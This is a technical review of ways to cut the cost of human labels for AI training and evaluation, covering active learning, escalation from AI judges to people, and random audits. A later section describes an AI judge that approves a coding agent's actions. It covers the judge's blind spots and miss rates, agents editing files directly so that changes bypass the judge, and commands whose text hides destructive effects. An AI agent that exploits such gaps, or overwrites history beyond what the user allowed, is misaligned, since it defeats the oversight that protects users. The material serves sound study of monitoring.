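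The larger problem is that Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels and altered many of the existing ones. They took the labels already in the two public datasets and revealed each one when the method selected that example for human labeling. Before that, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label that contradicted the model's prediction, which was 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. The resulting labels served as the correct answers in every experiment, including the "human only" row above.

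With the original human labels, the win rates were 51.0% on HH-RLHF and 59.4% on TL;DR, hardly better than with AI labels. Much of the advantage of "human" labels in the table therefore came from the cleaning. The cleaning used a reward model trained on every human label, so the experiment does not show that a developer could get the same result by collecting only 6% of the human labels.

Xu and colleagues explain that mistakes in the old labels cluster among the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people, so the method would have included those mistakes and spread them. They expect people to make fewer mistakes when they have far fewer pairs to label, which is plausible, but they did not test it. In real use, labelers would see mostly hard pairs, and each of their errors would enter the training data four times.

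### Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out to clean up public preference data, much of which AI models had labeled. They had human annotators check a relatively small set of pairs and used the checked pairs to guide a much larger amount of AI labeling.

In each of eight rounds, they trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the human labels. They then searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to each human-labeled pair, retrieving up to eight if the reward model had gotten that pair wrong. If it had been right with confidence p, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. Several AI judges labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. One human label could therefore affect many AI labels where the reward model was weak.

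These rounds produced about a million pairs. The researchers then checked tens of millions more automatically and kept 26 million. Their best model trained only on this set had eight billion parameters and averaged 85.8% across seven tests of reward models. The best earlier open model they tested was almost nine times as large and averaged 73.8%.

The parts of the method were tested separately in the first round. Filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Having people filter the data raised the score by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar human-labeled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over using AI judges alone.

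The annotators' working conditions mattered as well:

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the responses improved the reward model by just 0.4 points, an eighth of the gain with the full procedure. Buying fewer human labels therefore looks better if the developer spends some of the savings on making each label more reliable.

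These experiments are good evidence that careful human labels can be worth much more than AI labels, but weaker evidence for active learning. The search for weak spots mainly chose pairs for AI judges to label, and the 2.3-point gain came from people filtering a random sample. Liu and colleagues did not compare human labels on chosen pairs with the same number of human labels on random pairs.

### Near-ties or obvious differences

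The rules described so far favor pairs in which it is hard to tell which response is better. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead got their best results from pairs in which one response was probably much better than the other.

Thirty open models each wrote a response to every prompt. A group of small reward models predicted the quality of each response and how uncertain that prediction was, and a selection rule used these predictions to pick two responses to compare. An AI judge supplied every label by rating responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The researchers then updated the reward models and moved on to the next batch of prompts.

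The researchers used each finished dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The policy scores are averages over four tests.

| How the two responses were chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The least certain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that are both likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
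| One likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a tiny one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the comparisons with the least certain outcomes trained a worse policy than choosing at random. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that comparing two strong answers gives a noisy signal, while comparing a good answer with a poor one shows clearly what to imitate and avoid.

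This does not contradict Zhao and Jun's mathematics, because their goal is to predict the winner of every pair, so a near-tie counts as much as an obvious case. But a policy performs almost as well if it confuses two answers of nearly equal quality. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained with it.

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the best new rules beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones, hence the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on a full dataset collected without active selection.

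The savings may be small because an AI judge made the labels. At one cent per label, cutting 60,000 labels to 10,000 saves $500, but the method requires generating 1.8 million responses, 30 for each of 60,000 prompts. If people made the labels at $1 each, the same cut would save $50,000.

But the last row of the table raises a doubt about using people for this at all. That method replaces judgments with the assumption that a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters is better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. This gave the best policy in the table, although the same data made a poor reward model and worked less well with two other training methods. If the most useful pairs for training a policy are those with an obvious winner, an AI judge can probably label them, and human labels are better used elsewhere.

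### Active against random selection

Random selection is an important comparison because it requires no extra work and cannot systematically favor misleading examples. Zhou and Biyik's experiments, published in September 2026, include a test with real crowd labels in which active selection did not perform best.

Their main experiments used simulated robots that walk, twirl a pen or move through a maze. A reward model learned from 68 comparisons between short clips of behavior, 60 of them selected from a pool of 150,000 comparisons. At first a formula supplied the labels, and about 5–15% of them were wrong. With these labels, choosing comparisons by information gain was significantly better than choosing at random for three of the five ways of estimating uncertainty. The other two, including the researchers' own method, showed no significant difference.

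They then replaced the formula's labels with ones from human crowdworkers. Active selection did not beat random selection with any of the five methods.

This is a small test on robots with tiny reward models, so it may not carry over to language. None of the methods predicted the crowd's labels well, and choosing good examples can't help much if the model can't learn from them. Still, the contrast with the earlier result is a reason to be wary of relying on simulated labelers.

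Zhou and Biyik think the likely cause is that the crowdworkers wanted different things. If half of them prefer a robot that walks fast and half prefer one that walks steadily, no single score can describe both groups. A pair with one fast robot and one steady robot stays unpredictable however many people label it, so an uncertainty rule keeps choosing pairs like it. Information gain is supposed to avoid pairs whose labels are purely random, but it relies on the reward models' own estimates of how noisy the labels are. If those models assume a single labeler with consistent tastes, information gain can treat a real difference of opinion as uncertainty that another label would reduce.

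Ordinary mistakes can have a similar effect if they are more common on the chosen pairs. When the two answers are equally likely beforehand, a label from someone who is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information about the correct one. A label from someone who is right only 60% of the time carries 0.03 bits, about an eighteenth as much. A developer could take a majority vote, but would need about 40 independent labelers at 60% accuracy to get back to 90%. Labeling easier pairs would be cheaper. A later section discusses how far human accuracy actually falls on hard cases.

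The selection rule can also pick out human errors. RLTHF selects labels that contradict what the reward model has learned, and a careless human label contradicts it just as a wrong AI label does. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by altering their data.

The evidence for active selection is therefore strongest where labelers are consistent. In the studies where it clearly did better, the labels came from a formula, an AI judge or a cleaned dataset. So it is more likely to help with a few trained experts who share a written standard than with a large crowd whose tastes differ.

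A developer can check this before spending the whole budget. It could have people label 500 chosen pairs and 500 random ones, train a reward model on each set, and compare the two models on another random sample. At $1 a label, the training sets would cost $1,000.

### Whose preferences to ask about

If people want different things, a developer choosing examples for them to label is also choosing whose wishes the model will learn most accurately. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) makes that choice explicit. In its setup, an AI model predicts from each person's profile which of two responses that person would prefer. The developer can replace some of these predictions with people's actual answers.

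They first estimate how wrong each prediction is likely to be. If the model gives response A a probability p, and three other models give it an average probability μ, the expected error is

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Suppose the model assigns A a probability of 90%, but the other models assign it only 30%. Then s is 0.57. If the model assigns A 50%, s is 0.25 whatever the other models predict. So this rule can choose an example for people to label when the model is confident but the other models' predictions differ, while uncertainty sampling would skip that example.

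The researchers then adjust the score according to whom the label would help. The value of a label is roughly

s × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here w is the priority the developer gives that person, and U is how accurately the data already represents them, from 0 to 1. When ρ is 1, the last term disappears, so U makes no difference. Lower values of ρ give more weight to people whom the AI predicts badly. When ρ is −5, a person with a U of 0.75 gets about 59% more weight than one with a U of 0.85.

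Such weights are used because maximizing average accuracy can leave one group badly represented. Ding and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's needs.

They tested the method on several collections of role-played people, collecting answers for 20% of the comparisons. In the Africa collection, the average accuracy of the data, measured as 100 × U, was 81.9 with AI predictions alone. It rose to 85.5 when they picked comparisons at random, 86.8 with uncertainty sampling, and 90.4 with their own rule.

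Next they gave a random tenth of the people double priority and set ρ to −5. That group's score rose from 90.4 to 94.4, while the overall average fell only from 90.4 to 90.2 and the score for the worst-represented tenth fell from 87.5 to 87.1. The low value of ρ limited everyone else's losses. With ρ at 1, double priority sent more than a third of the budget to the favored tenth across the four main collections.

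Policies trained on the 20% of answers chosen this way, with AI predictions for the rest, gained 75–86% as much average accuracy as policies trained on all the true answers. With uncertainty sampling under the same priorities, the figure was 40–49%. However, the gain from training on all the true answers was probably only one or two percentage points, judging from the reported differences between methods.

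The choice of priorities also affected the policies much less than it affected the data. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues tried four settings, each measure of a policy's accuracy on people from the training data varied by at most 0.13 points across those settings. The choice of method mattered more, since their rule beat random selection and uncertainty sampling by at least 0.37 points.

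These experiments did not collect new preferences from people either. The "human" answers for the role-played people were synthetic labels already in the dataset. Thirteen human raters compared some of the trained policies' responses, judging how well each suited the person described. On average, they ranked the policy trained on 20% of the answers about the same as the one trained on all of them, but they ranked the policy trained on all the answers first more often (38% of the time, versus 27%).

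## Accepting confident AI verdicts and escalating the rest

Often a developer needs only correct verdicts on finished outputs or on actions waiting for approval, not labels for training a model. One way to get these verdicts at a lower price is to escalate to a stronger model or a person only when the AI judge is unsure. The subtitle of *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarizes this approach as "Accept When Confident, Escalate When Unsure."

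As with active learning, the argument is that most human judgments would only confirm a cheap AI verdict. If the AI judge's confidence shows which cases it is likely to get wrong, the developer can pay people to judge only those cases.

### When a human judgment is worth its price

Let c be the AI judge's chance of being right on a case, h a person's chance of being right, L the cost of an error and k the price of a human judgment. Accepting the AI's verdict has an expected cost of (1 − c)L. Escalating costs k, plus (1 − h)L for the errors that people make. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

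(h − c) × L > k

Suppose an error costs $50, a human judgment costs $2 and people are right 90% of the time. To justify the $2, the person has to be more accurate than the AI by at least 2/50, or four percentage points, so the developer should escalate when the AI's confidence c is below 0.86.

The rule extends one that Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. In Chow's rule, an error carries a penalty of 1, declining carries a fixed penalty, and the system should decline when its chance of error is greater than the penalty for declining. If that penalty is 0.2, for instance, the system should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. The penalty for declining must be below 0.5 for declining to make sense on a two-way choice,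 according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), because a random guess is wrong only half the time.

A fixed cost of declining assumes that the person who takes over is always right. In the example above, that assumption would raise the threshold from 0.86 to 0.96, and the developer would pay for human judgments on many cases where the AI was the better judge. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) avoids this assumption by letting the cost depend on what the expert predicts. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding rule for a cascade of two models, which is to use the more expensive model when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds its cost.

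The threshold therefore can never rise above h, however much an error costs. At $1,000 per error, it is 0.898. Even when errors are expensive, a developer shouldn't replace an AI verdict that is 95% likely to be right with a human verdict that is 90% likely to be right, but could pay for a better second opinion. If three people err independently, their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time and costs $6, which raises the threshold to 0.966.

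Escalation is rarely worthwhile when errors are cheap. If an error costs $5, the person has to be more accurate than the AI by more than 40 percentage points. That is impossible on a two-way choice if the person is right 90% of the time and the AI does at least as well as guessing. A single wrong training label may well cost less than $5, so the rule seems better suited to approving actions than to routine training labels, unless a label also teaches the model about other cases.

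In practice, developers usually compare c with a single threshold and ignore how h varies between cases. Suppose the AI is 60% likely to be right on a question of taste, and people are 62% likely to be. On a question about contract law, the AI is 80% likely to be right and a lawyer is 95% likely to be. A confidence threshold sends the question of taste to a person first because the AI is less confident about it. But if each error costs $50, the gain in accuracy from human review is worth $1 on the question of taste and $7.50 on the legal question.

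Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence alone is enough to decide which cases to escalate when ranking cases by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the gain from escalating. This holds if the second judge is equally accurate on every case. Confidence alone can fail when the second judge is a specialist, when some labels are too noisy for any judge to predict, or when the new cases differ from the training data. In these settings, they got better results by training a small model to predict the gain.

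The confidence figures may also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off in that case, and proposes a different threshold for each class. For an AI judge approving actions, that could mean requiring more confidence for a "safe" verdict than for an "unsafe" one.

### An example with 10,000 cases

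Suppose an AI judge gives confident verdicts on 8,000 of 10,000 cases, and 96% of those verdicts are correct. It is correct on 66% of the other 2,000. It makes 320 errors on the first group and 680 on the second, or 1,000 in all.

The developer sends the 2,000 unsure cases to people, who judge 80% of them correctly. People make 400 errors on these cases, so total errors fall to 720. At the prices used above, the human judgments cost $4,000 and prevent 280 errors worth $14,000.

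If people are right on only 66% of these cases, the developer spends $4,000 and gains nothing. People have to be right 70% of the time for the developer to break even. The relevant accuracy is on the cases people are sent, where it may be much lower than on a random sample.

Even perfect reviewers would miss the 320 confident errors, because they never see those cases. Leaving those errors is reasonable at these prices, since having a perfect reviewer check the confident cases would raise accuracy on them by four points, which is worth $2 per case and costs $2. But the developer gets no warning if the 96% figure is wrong. If the judge were right on only 90% of the confident cases, there would be 800 confident errors, and the escalated cases would look the same.

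The plan also depends on the AI judge being less accurate when it is unsure. If it were right on 90% of the unsure cases too, it would make only 200 errors on them. People who were right on 80% of those cases would make 400, so escalation would raise the total number of errors from 1,000 to 1,200.

Escalating to a stronger model is much cheaper than escalating to a human. If the model costs five cents per judgment, it has to be only 0.1 points more accurate to be worth using. But two models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated about 96% of the confident errors sampled from a cheaper judge.

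### Setting the threshold with human labels

The cost rule requires a value for L, which many developers would have to guess. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) has the developer choose a target instead, such as the judge agreeing with people on 90% of the cases it decides.

People first label 500 cases, and the AI judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each. The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how many verdicts above it disagree with the human labels. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops when there is no longer strong enough evidence that it will meet the target.

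Because the sample is small, the method uses an upper bound on the disagreement rate instead of the observed rate. The bound is the highest true rate at which there would still be a 10% chance of seeing this few disagreements. Suppose 200 of the 500 cases are above some threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 14 of them, the observed rate is 7% and the upper bound is just under 10%, so the threshold passes. With 15 disagreements, it would fail.

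The judge is then guaranteed, with at least 90% probability, to agree with people on at least 90% of the cases it decides. The probability is over the random choice of the 500 cases. A developer can choose other values for both percentages.

#### Simulated annotators

The guarantee holds for almost any measure of confidence, but with a poor measure the judge decides few cases. Jung and colleagues found that the usual measures greatly overstated how often the judge would agree with people. On a set of chatbot comparisons, the probability GPT-4 assigned to its verdict differed from its actual rate of agreement by an average of 22 percentage points. The gap was about as large when they asked the model to state its confidence.

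Their alternative imitates a panel of human labelers. The prompt contains five comparisons labeled by one person, and the judge predicts which response that person would prefer in a new comparison. The method repeats this with examples from four other people and averages the five sets of probabilities, so confidence is low when the predictions conflict.

This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 9.5. It also raised the chance that a correct verdict had a higher confidence score than an incorrect one from 64% to 72%, where 50% is no better than random. Imitating people may account for little of this improvement, though. When the researchers assigned random labels to the examples, the gap still fell to 11 points and the chance still rose to 70.5%, so much of the benefit seems to come from asking several times with different examples.

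#### The cascade and its results

Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, in order from cheapest to most expensive. Each judge has its own confidence threshold, and a case remains undecided if no judge meets its threshold. To keep the overall guarantee, the method divides the permitted 10% chance of failure equally among the judges.

They tested the cascade on summaries from the TL;DR dataset, with a target of 90% agreement. They ran the test 1,000 times, each time with a different random set of 500 calibration cases.

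| Method | Cases decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with the lowest threshold that met the target on the 500 cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

When GPT-4's threshold was set from the observed rate of disagreement instead of the upper bound, GPT-4 decided only slightly more cases than the cascade did, but missed the target in more than half of the runs.

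On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time. The cascade met a target of 80% agreement while deciding 79.1% of the cases, and the two cheaper models made 88.1% of those decisions. These models are now old, and current judges could probably decide more cases.

Imitating five people multiplies the number of calls to the judge, so the full cascade can cost more than asking GPT-4 once. At an 85% target, it cost 2.8 times as much. A version with one simulated annotator cost about a third less than GPT-4 and decided nearly as many cases, 60.9% compared with 63.2%.

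The cost of human labels matters more. On TL;DR, the cascade would leave about 4,430 of 10,000 cases undecided. Having people judge them at $1 each would cost $4,430, and the calibration labels would cost another $500. The total is about half the cost of having people judge everything. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the hundredfold difference in price between a human and an AI label.

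#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the cases the AI judges decide. It doesn't cover the accuracy of the people who receive the rest, which Jung and colleagues did not test. The undecided cases were harder for people too. When Jung and colleagues collected several human labels for a sample of Chatbot Arena cases, an average of 90% of people chose the majority answer on cases the cascade decided, compared with 82% on those it left undecided.

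*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has the same gap. Its judge searches the web when it is unsure, tries again with what it found, and flags the case for human review if it is still unsure. According to a footnote, the human review was not implemented and these cases were excluded.

The guarantee also holds only on average. A judge could agree with people on 90% of the cases it decided and still be wrong about nearly all the cases involving medical doses, if there were few enough of them. The target is agreement with the majority of labelers, so the AI judge can meet it by repeating their mistakes.

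The most important assumption is that new cases resemble the 500 calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on responses from one group of chatbots and judging responses from another. The cascade still met each target in at least 90% of runs, but it decided fewer cases as the target rose, from 72% at an 80% target to 55% at 85% and 32% at 90%.

A new group of chatbots is a smaller change than a new task or a policy that has learned to produce responses the judge rates highly. After any of these changes, a developer can collect another 500 labels for about $500, but must first notice the change.

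### Escalation in content moderation

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies the cost rule to content moderation. The AI judge answers with one of four digits, meaning no, yes, not enough evidence, or not settled by the policy. A small statistical model, trained on cases with known answers, then predicts whether the verdict is right from the probability the judge assigned to each digit and the confidence it stated.

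The last two digits help determine where a case should go. A senior reviewer can look at a video with a missing transcript. If the policy doesn't settle the question, the people who write it can fix it, which may prevent many later escalations.

In one test, GPT-4o mini made 150 errors in about 900 judgments of text. The best simple measure of confidence sent 331 cases to reviewers, while the new method sent 148. Bachar and colleagues report that this cut the cost from $132 to $38.

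The dollar figures exaggerate the benefit because the formula counts each caught error twice. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error, so if a missed error costs $1, reviewing a wrong verdict saves about $0.36. But their formula assigns a cost of $1 to accepting the wrong verdict and −$0.36 to reviewing it, a saving of $1.36.

The reported figures imply that both methods caught roughly 100 of the 150 errors. If each error is counted once, the simple measure cost about $219 and the new method about $123, while accepting every verdict would have cost $127. For the other six judges tested on this dataset, the same calculation shows no saving over accepting every verdict.

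The new method is still much better at choosing which cases to review, since it caught about as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But when a review costs 64% as much as an error, a review is worthwhile only if the AI's verdict is at least 64% likely to be wrong, even if reviewers never make mistakes. About 68% of the verdicts sent to reviewers were wrong, so escalation barely broke even. Escalation would be far more worthwhile where an error costs 25 times as much as a review, as in the $50 example.

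### Escalating only when a judge raises an alarm

A different kind of cascade escalates the cases that a cheap judge flags as dangerous, regardless of the judge's confidence. Anthropic uses one to approve the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and describes the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026).

Some actions need no approval from the AI judge. Reading files is always allowed, and so is editing most files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a quick filter, a language model that answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. The action runs if the filter allows it. If the filter flags it, the same model considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.

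The judge model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from talking the judge into approving something, and makes it harder for instructions hidden in a web page to influence the verdict.

Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions:

| Measure | Quick filter alone | Filter and slower check |
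|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. This follows from the design. If the filter misses a share m₁ of dangerous actions, and the slower check wrongly clears a share m₂ of the dangerous ones it receives, the total share missed is

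m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

The overall miss rate can't be lower than the filter's own miss rate, m₁, because the slower check never receives the actions the filter allows. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, the filter allows 66 and flags 934. An overall miss rate of 17% means the slower check wrongly clears about 104 of those 934.

If a judge thinks an action is probably safe but isn't sure, escalation on doubt sends the action to a better judge, who can still block it, while an alarm system lets it run. Telling the alarm system's filter to block when in doubt reduces this problem by turning many doubtful approvals into alarms. The alarm system's slower check can also correct a false alarm that the filter was sure about, whereas escalation on doubt would let that verdict stand.

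Whether the slower check is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the check prevents about 810 false alarms and allows about one additional dangerous action. It is worthwhile if that action does less harm than the false alarms would. This is probably true of a small mistake in a test project, but probably not of deleting a production database.

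The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases. If these were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

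Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge's miss rate has since fallen from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks designed by the safety organization Apollo Research, mainly because the judge now receives more information about the user's project. Apollo built these attacks to defeat the judge, so the rates aren't comparable with the 17%. By November 2026, the approval system was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

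#### When a person gets involved

When an alarm blocks an action, the system normally notifies the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The system asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

False alarms cluster, whereas if they were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would almost never produce three in a row. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation, explains that repeated blocks usually mean the judge lacks information about the user's systems. Automatic approval resumes once the user approves the next action.

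When nobody was available to ask, the March version ended the session after that many blocks. The later rules in the documentation still block the action but let the agent keep working.

This system uses people much more sparingly than the 10,000-case example does. They see cases only after the judge repeatedly blocks actions, so they cannot catch a dangerous action that it allowed. Anthropic's reason is that users had been approving 93% of requests and had stopped paying close attention. In its later trial, discussed below, people also caught far fewer dangerous commands than the AI judge did.

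### Dangers the judge cannot see

The rules that let some actions skip the judge are also part of the cascade, and nothing later can correct their mistakes. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the system on requests that were deliberately ambiguous about what the agent was allowed to change. The system missed 81% of the dangerous actions, though its miss rate should be lower on ordinary requests. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often edited files directly. The judge never reviewed those edits, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something.

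Even when an action reaches the judge, its text may not reveal what it does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that cleans up a project before rebuilding it. In one project the command deletes temporary files, but in another the script it runs also deletes the source code. A judge that sees only the command, however strong the model, has the same information in both cases and should be equally confident in both, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

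Wu and colleagues solve this by running the command first, in an isolated copy of the workspace without network access. The system records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. An AI judge then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the judge approves, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

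The researchers tested the method on 102 tasks with harmful behavior hidden inside a tool. The method allowed harm in 7.8% of them, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems, and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks. The researchers designed these tasks to expose the weakness of judging by text alone, but the method also did best on a broader existing benchmark, where it allowed harm in 6.7% of tasks, compared with at least 14.8% for the other systems.

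It can therefore be better to spend money on more information than on a more expensive judge. But a trial run works only for effects that the system can undo. Restoring the files does not unsend an email or reverse a change to a live database outside the isolated copy, so a judge still has to decide on such actions before they happen.

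## Correcting AI labels with a random human sample

In a fourth approach, the AI judge labels every case and people judge a random audit sample. Every case is equally likely to be sampled, so each kind of mistake appears in the sample at about the rate the judge makes it, including kinds that nobody thought to look for. Escalation, by contrast, leaves the judge's confident mistakes uncorrected, and active learning finds only the mistakes that a selection rule can predict.

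In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, escalation could not show whether the judge was right on 96% of its confident verdicts or only 90%. If people judged a random 500 of the cases with confident verdicts, they would find about 20 mistakes at 96% accuracy and about 50 at 90%. A sample would almost never contain 50 mistakes by chance if the accuracy were 96%, so the audit could distinguish between the two rates.

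An audit measures how often the judge is wrong, but it doesn't find most of the individual mistakes. It is therefore better suited to evaluation, where the developer wants a statistic, than to approving actions one at a time. An audit is also likely to miss very rare errors. If the judge makes a disastrous mistake in one case in 10,000, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including one.

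### The corrected estimate

The usual way to combine the two kinds of label is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight papers that use it to evaluate AI, and extends PPI to rankings in which earlier results determine which models to compare next.

Let G be the AI judge's label for an output (1 for bad, 0 for good) and H a person's label. The AI judge labels N outputs. It also labels n others chosen at random, which people judge as well. The estimated rate of bad outputs is

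(mean of G over the N outputs) + (mean of H − G over the audit sample)

Suppose the AI judge flags 12.5% of 10,000 outputs. In an audit sample of 450, it flags 63 (14.0%), while people judge 50 of the 450 to be bad (11.1%). The human rate is 2.9 points lower than the AI rate, so subtracting 2.9 points from 12.5% gives a corrected estimate of 9.6%.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. If the judge would flag a share p of all outputs and people would call a share θ bad, the first mean averages p and the second averages θ − p, so their sum averages θ. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for samples of any size. But people can be wrong, so θ may differ from the true rate. In the earlier case where people erred on 5% of outputs, PPI would move the AI judge's estimate from 12.5% to 14%, further from the true rate of 10%.

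The variance of the estimate is

Var(G)/N + Var(H − G)/n

The developer can make the first term as small as they like by adding AI labels, but only human labels reduce the second. If the judge and the people disagree often, the second term can be larger than Var(H)/n, the variance from using the human labels alone, and the correction then makes the estimate worse. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) includes a test with a small Qwen model as the judge. Using its raw ratings was equivalent to having 2% more human labels on one task and 40% fewer on a task involving code. The confidence intervals were still accurate, but on the second task they were wider than without the judge.

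### Weighting the correction

The remedy is to decide how much to rely on the AI labels. The weighted estimate is

(mean of H in the audit sample) + λ × (mean of G over the N outputs − mean of G in the audit sample)

This uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and equals the estimate above when λ is 1. The term in brackets shows whether the audit sample is typical. Here the judge flagged 14.0% of the audit sample but only 12.5% of the other outputs, so the sample probably contains too many bad outputs by chance, and the estimate should be lowered slightly.

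The best weight is

λ = Cov(H, G) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(G)]

and the variance is then

(Var(H)/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI labels. This is never higher than Var(H)/n. A developer has to estimate λ from the same labels, though, which adds some error when there are few of them.

In the worked example from the start, 10% of outputs are bad, and the AI judge misses 20% of those and flags 5% of the good ones. Var(H) is 0.09, Var(G) is 0.109 and the covariance is 0.0675, so ρ² is about 0.46. With unlimited AI labels, the variance of the estimate would fall to 54% of what it is with human labels alone. Each human label would then do as much to reduce variance as 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, human labels without the AI judge.

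The table shows what about $1,000 buys at $2 per human label and a cent per AI label.

| Plan | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels | 1.34 points |
| 450 human and 10,000 AI labels, λ = 1 | 1.24 points |
| 450 human and 10,000 AI labels, best λ (0.59) | 1.06 points |

With the best weight, the estimate in the example becomes 10.2%. To get the same standard error with human labels alone, a developer would need about 810 labels, costing $1,620. Using the AI judge therefore cuts the cost by more than a third, which is useful but far less than the two-hundredfold difference in price between human and AI labels might suggest.

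### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited AI labels.

They first prove that no unbiased method that uses a random audit sample and only the yes-or-no labels can beat weighted PPI, so the gain is at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They then prove that ρ² can't be above 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model.

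A judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades is a poor guide to where the model failed, because at least half of the answers it marks wrong are right. Suppose the model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. The judge then makes at least 10 mistakes when it marks the answers. If it catches 7 of the 10 wrong answers, it misses 3, so it must also mark at least 7 right answers wrong. However many wrong answers it catches, it marks at least as many right answers wrong. At best, it catches all 10 wrong answers and marks 10 right ones wrong, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and makes each human label worth 1.8 labels without the judge.

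The judge in the worked example is slightly better than this. It agrees with people on 93.5% of outputs, while 90% of the model's outputs are good. Suppose the developer improves the model until only 2% of its outputs are bad. Out of 1,000 outputs, the same judge catches 16 of the 20 bad ones and wrongly flags 49 good ones. Its agreement with people rises to 94.7%, but it saves fewer human labels, because ρ² falls to 0.18 and each human label is worth only 1.2 labels collected without the judge.

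In practice the gains are often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues used one model's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as the answer key for marking other models. With these AI labels added, each human label was worth less than two human labels alone, and often much less, except when leading models of the time marked the far weaker Llama-2-7B. The value stayed below two even when GPT-4 marked Llama-3-70B, which is also a weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot responses, the value with GPT-4 as the judge came close to two for some models but never reached it.

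Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the gain rose slightly above two for Llama-3-70B but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

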